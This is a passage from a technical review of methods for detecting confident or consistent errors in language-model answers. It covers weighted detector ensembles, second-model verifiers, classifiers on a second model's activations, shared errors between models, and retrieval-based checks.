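### Ensembles with tuned weights

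Bouchard and Chauhan's ensemble is a weighted average of detector scores, each converted to a confidence between 0 and 1. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The best weights depend on the model and the task, so the user can tune them. A program tries different weights on answers already marked right or wrong and keeps those with the highest AUROC. It can also choose the weights and the cut-off together to maximize the F1 score.

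The test covered four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and six sets of 1,000 questions, with 15 samples per question. The ensemble had a higher AUROC than any of its components in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, and the highest F1 score in 16.

These counts don't show how much the ensemble helps. The winning AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, but Bouchard and Chauhan plot the other scores without listing the margins, so some wins may be too small to matter. The comparison favors the single detectors in one way, because the best one was chosen using the test results, while the ensemble's weights came from other answers. But an ensemble can put all its weight on one detector, so it should rarely do much worse than the best one if it has enough answers to learn from.

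The most useful evidence for combining signals comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, its samples matched the main answer at least 99% of the time, and the detectors that compare samples had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.56. On one of these sets, AI2-ARC, the length-normalized token probability still reached 0.93. Token probabilities can therefore be informative even when the samples match. A model may pick the same option every time whether that option's probability is 0.99 or 0.9999, and only the token probabilities show the difference.

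The average logprob did much worse on the consistent errors that Tan and colleagues collected, with an AUROC of 0.56. One possible reason is that their answers were free text, where uncertainty about wording affects the average, while a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. The good result on AI2-ARC may therefore not carry over to longer answers, and the average logprob can't be computed for a closed model that hides its token probabilities.

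Part of the ensemble's advantage may also come from other models. It could include verdicts from three judges (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash), so most answers had at least two judges that had not written them. In eight of the 24 combinations, a judge was the best single detector. The ensemble's 18 wins therefore don't show that combining a model's own signals would work as well.

Tuning an ensemble also requires graded answers. Bouchard and Chauhan tuned each ensemble on four-fifths of the answers, up to 800, and tested it on the rest. A program can grade multiple-choice answers, but people may have to grade free text. If the graded set contains few consistent errors, tuning will favor detectors that catch inconsistent ones.

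### Asking a second model the same question

A second model may not make the same error as the first. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) began by examining how much more information the first model's samples could provide. They trained a neural network on labelled answers to detect errors as well as it could from the entailment scores between ten samples. The best existing detectors did almost as well, so new ways of comparing the same samples would probably improve detection only slightly.

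Xue and colleagues therefore had a second model, called the verifier, answer the same question ten times. They averaged the disagreement among the first model's answers with the disagreement between the two models:

Score = (1 − λ) × disagreement within the first model + λ × disagreement between the models

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the first model answers 1931 five times, and the verifier answers 1928 four times and 1931 once. The disagreement is 0 within the first model and 0.8 between the two models. With λ at 0.5, the score is 0.4, so the false belief now shows up in the score.

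Comparing each model with a Llama 3 70B verifier raised the AUROC by up to about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions, averaged over the models checked. Most refinements of single-model detectors achieve smaller gains. Even a verifier weaker than the model it checked could help, although it worked best when given an intermediate weight or used on only some of the questions.

Running a large verifier on every question takes a lot of compute, so Xue and colleagues also propose a two-stage version. It accepts an answer if the first model's samples agree closely, flags it if they disagree strongly, and calls the verifier only for the cases in between. This kept 95% of the gain in AUROC while skipping between 13.5% and 28% of the verifier calls.

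However, the shortcut accepts the false bridge answer without calling the verifier, because all five samples agree. It saves money by skipping the verifier where a second model is most needed to catch consistent errors. A user worried about such errors could turn off automatic acceptance and skip the verifier only when the samples disagree enough to flag the answer. Xue and colleagues did not test this setup separately.

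### A second model that only reads the answer

Tan and colleagues give the second model the question and the first model's answer, then train a small classifier on the second model's activations to recognize errors. This requires no sampling from the second model. Combining this classifier with one on the first model's activations raised the average AUROC on consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when the training answers came from the other set of questions.

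The second model may be enough to detect consistent errors without the first model's activations. The table gives AUROCs for detecting these errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, with training answers also from SciQ. A classifier on Qwen2.5 7B's own activations scored 0.825.

| Second model | Second model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
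| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

A model less than half the size of Qwen2.5 7B, given only the text, did almost as well as the classifier that read Qwen2.5 7B's own activations. Users could therefore apply this method to a closed model by running a separate open model on its text. They would still need labelled answers from the closed model to train the classifier, and Tan and colleagues tested only open models.

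### When two models make the same mistake

Comparing two models' answers fails when both models have learned the same falsehood. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. This is encouraging, but Llama was five times as large and probably answered more questions correctly. Two models of similar size, or two trained on similar text, could share more errors.

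The overlap also depends on which model one starts from. Darshan and colleagues compared LLaDA and Dream on 347 questions that both got wrong. LLaDA repeated an error on 248 of them and Dream on 84. Both did so on 67 questions, which is 27% of LLaDA's total but 80% of Dream's. The two models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer, and a detector that compares their answers would catch the cases where they differed.

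Disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, so using a second model also causes false alarms. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and 40 of the wrong ones are consistent errors. If the second model shares 10% of these errors, it exposes the other 36. But if it gives a different answer on 10% of the questions that the first model got right, it raises 90 false alarms. A more accurate second model raises fewer false alarms, but someone with access to such a model might do better to use its answers instead.

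### Looking up the answer

A retrieval-based check finds documents about the question and compares the answer with them. A search for the bridge could return a page that gives 1928, and an entailment model would classify the answer of 1931 as contradicting it. Unlike the four signals, this check can expose a falsehood that every available model has learned. Chakrabarti likewise argues that black-box detectors need some reference outside the model.

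Comparing the document with the answer directly is safer than giving the document to the model and trusting its next reply. Kim and colleagues found that confident errors that persist under every rewording are the hardest to correct, even when the model receives outside knowledge. Retrieval can also fail because the search misses the right page or the page is out of date. If the model learned 1931 from a mistake that many websites have copied, the search may return one of those websites and confirm the error.
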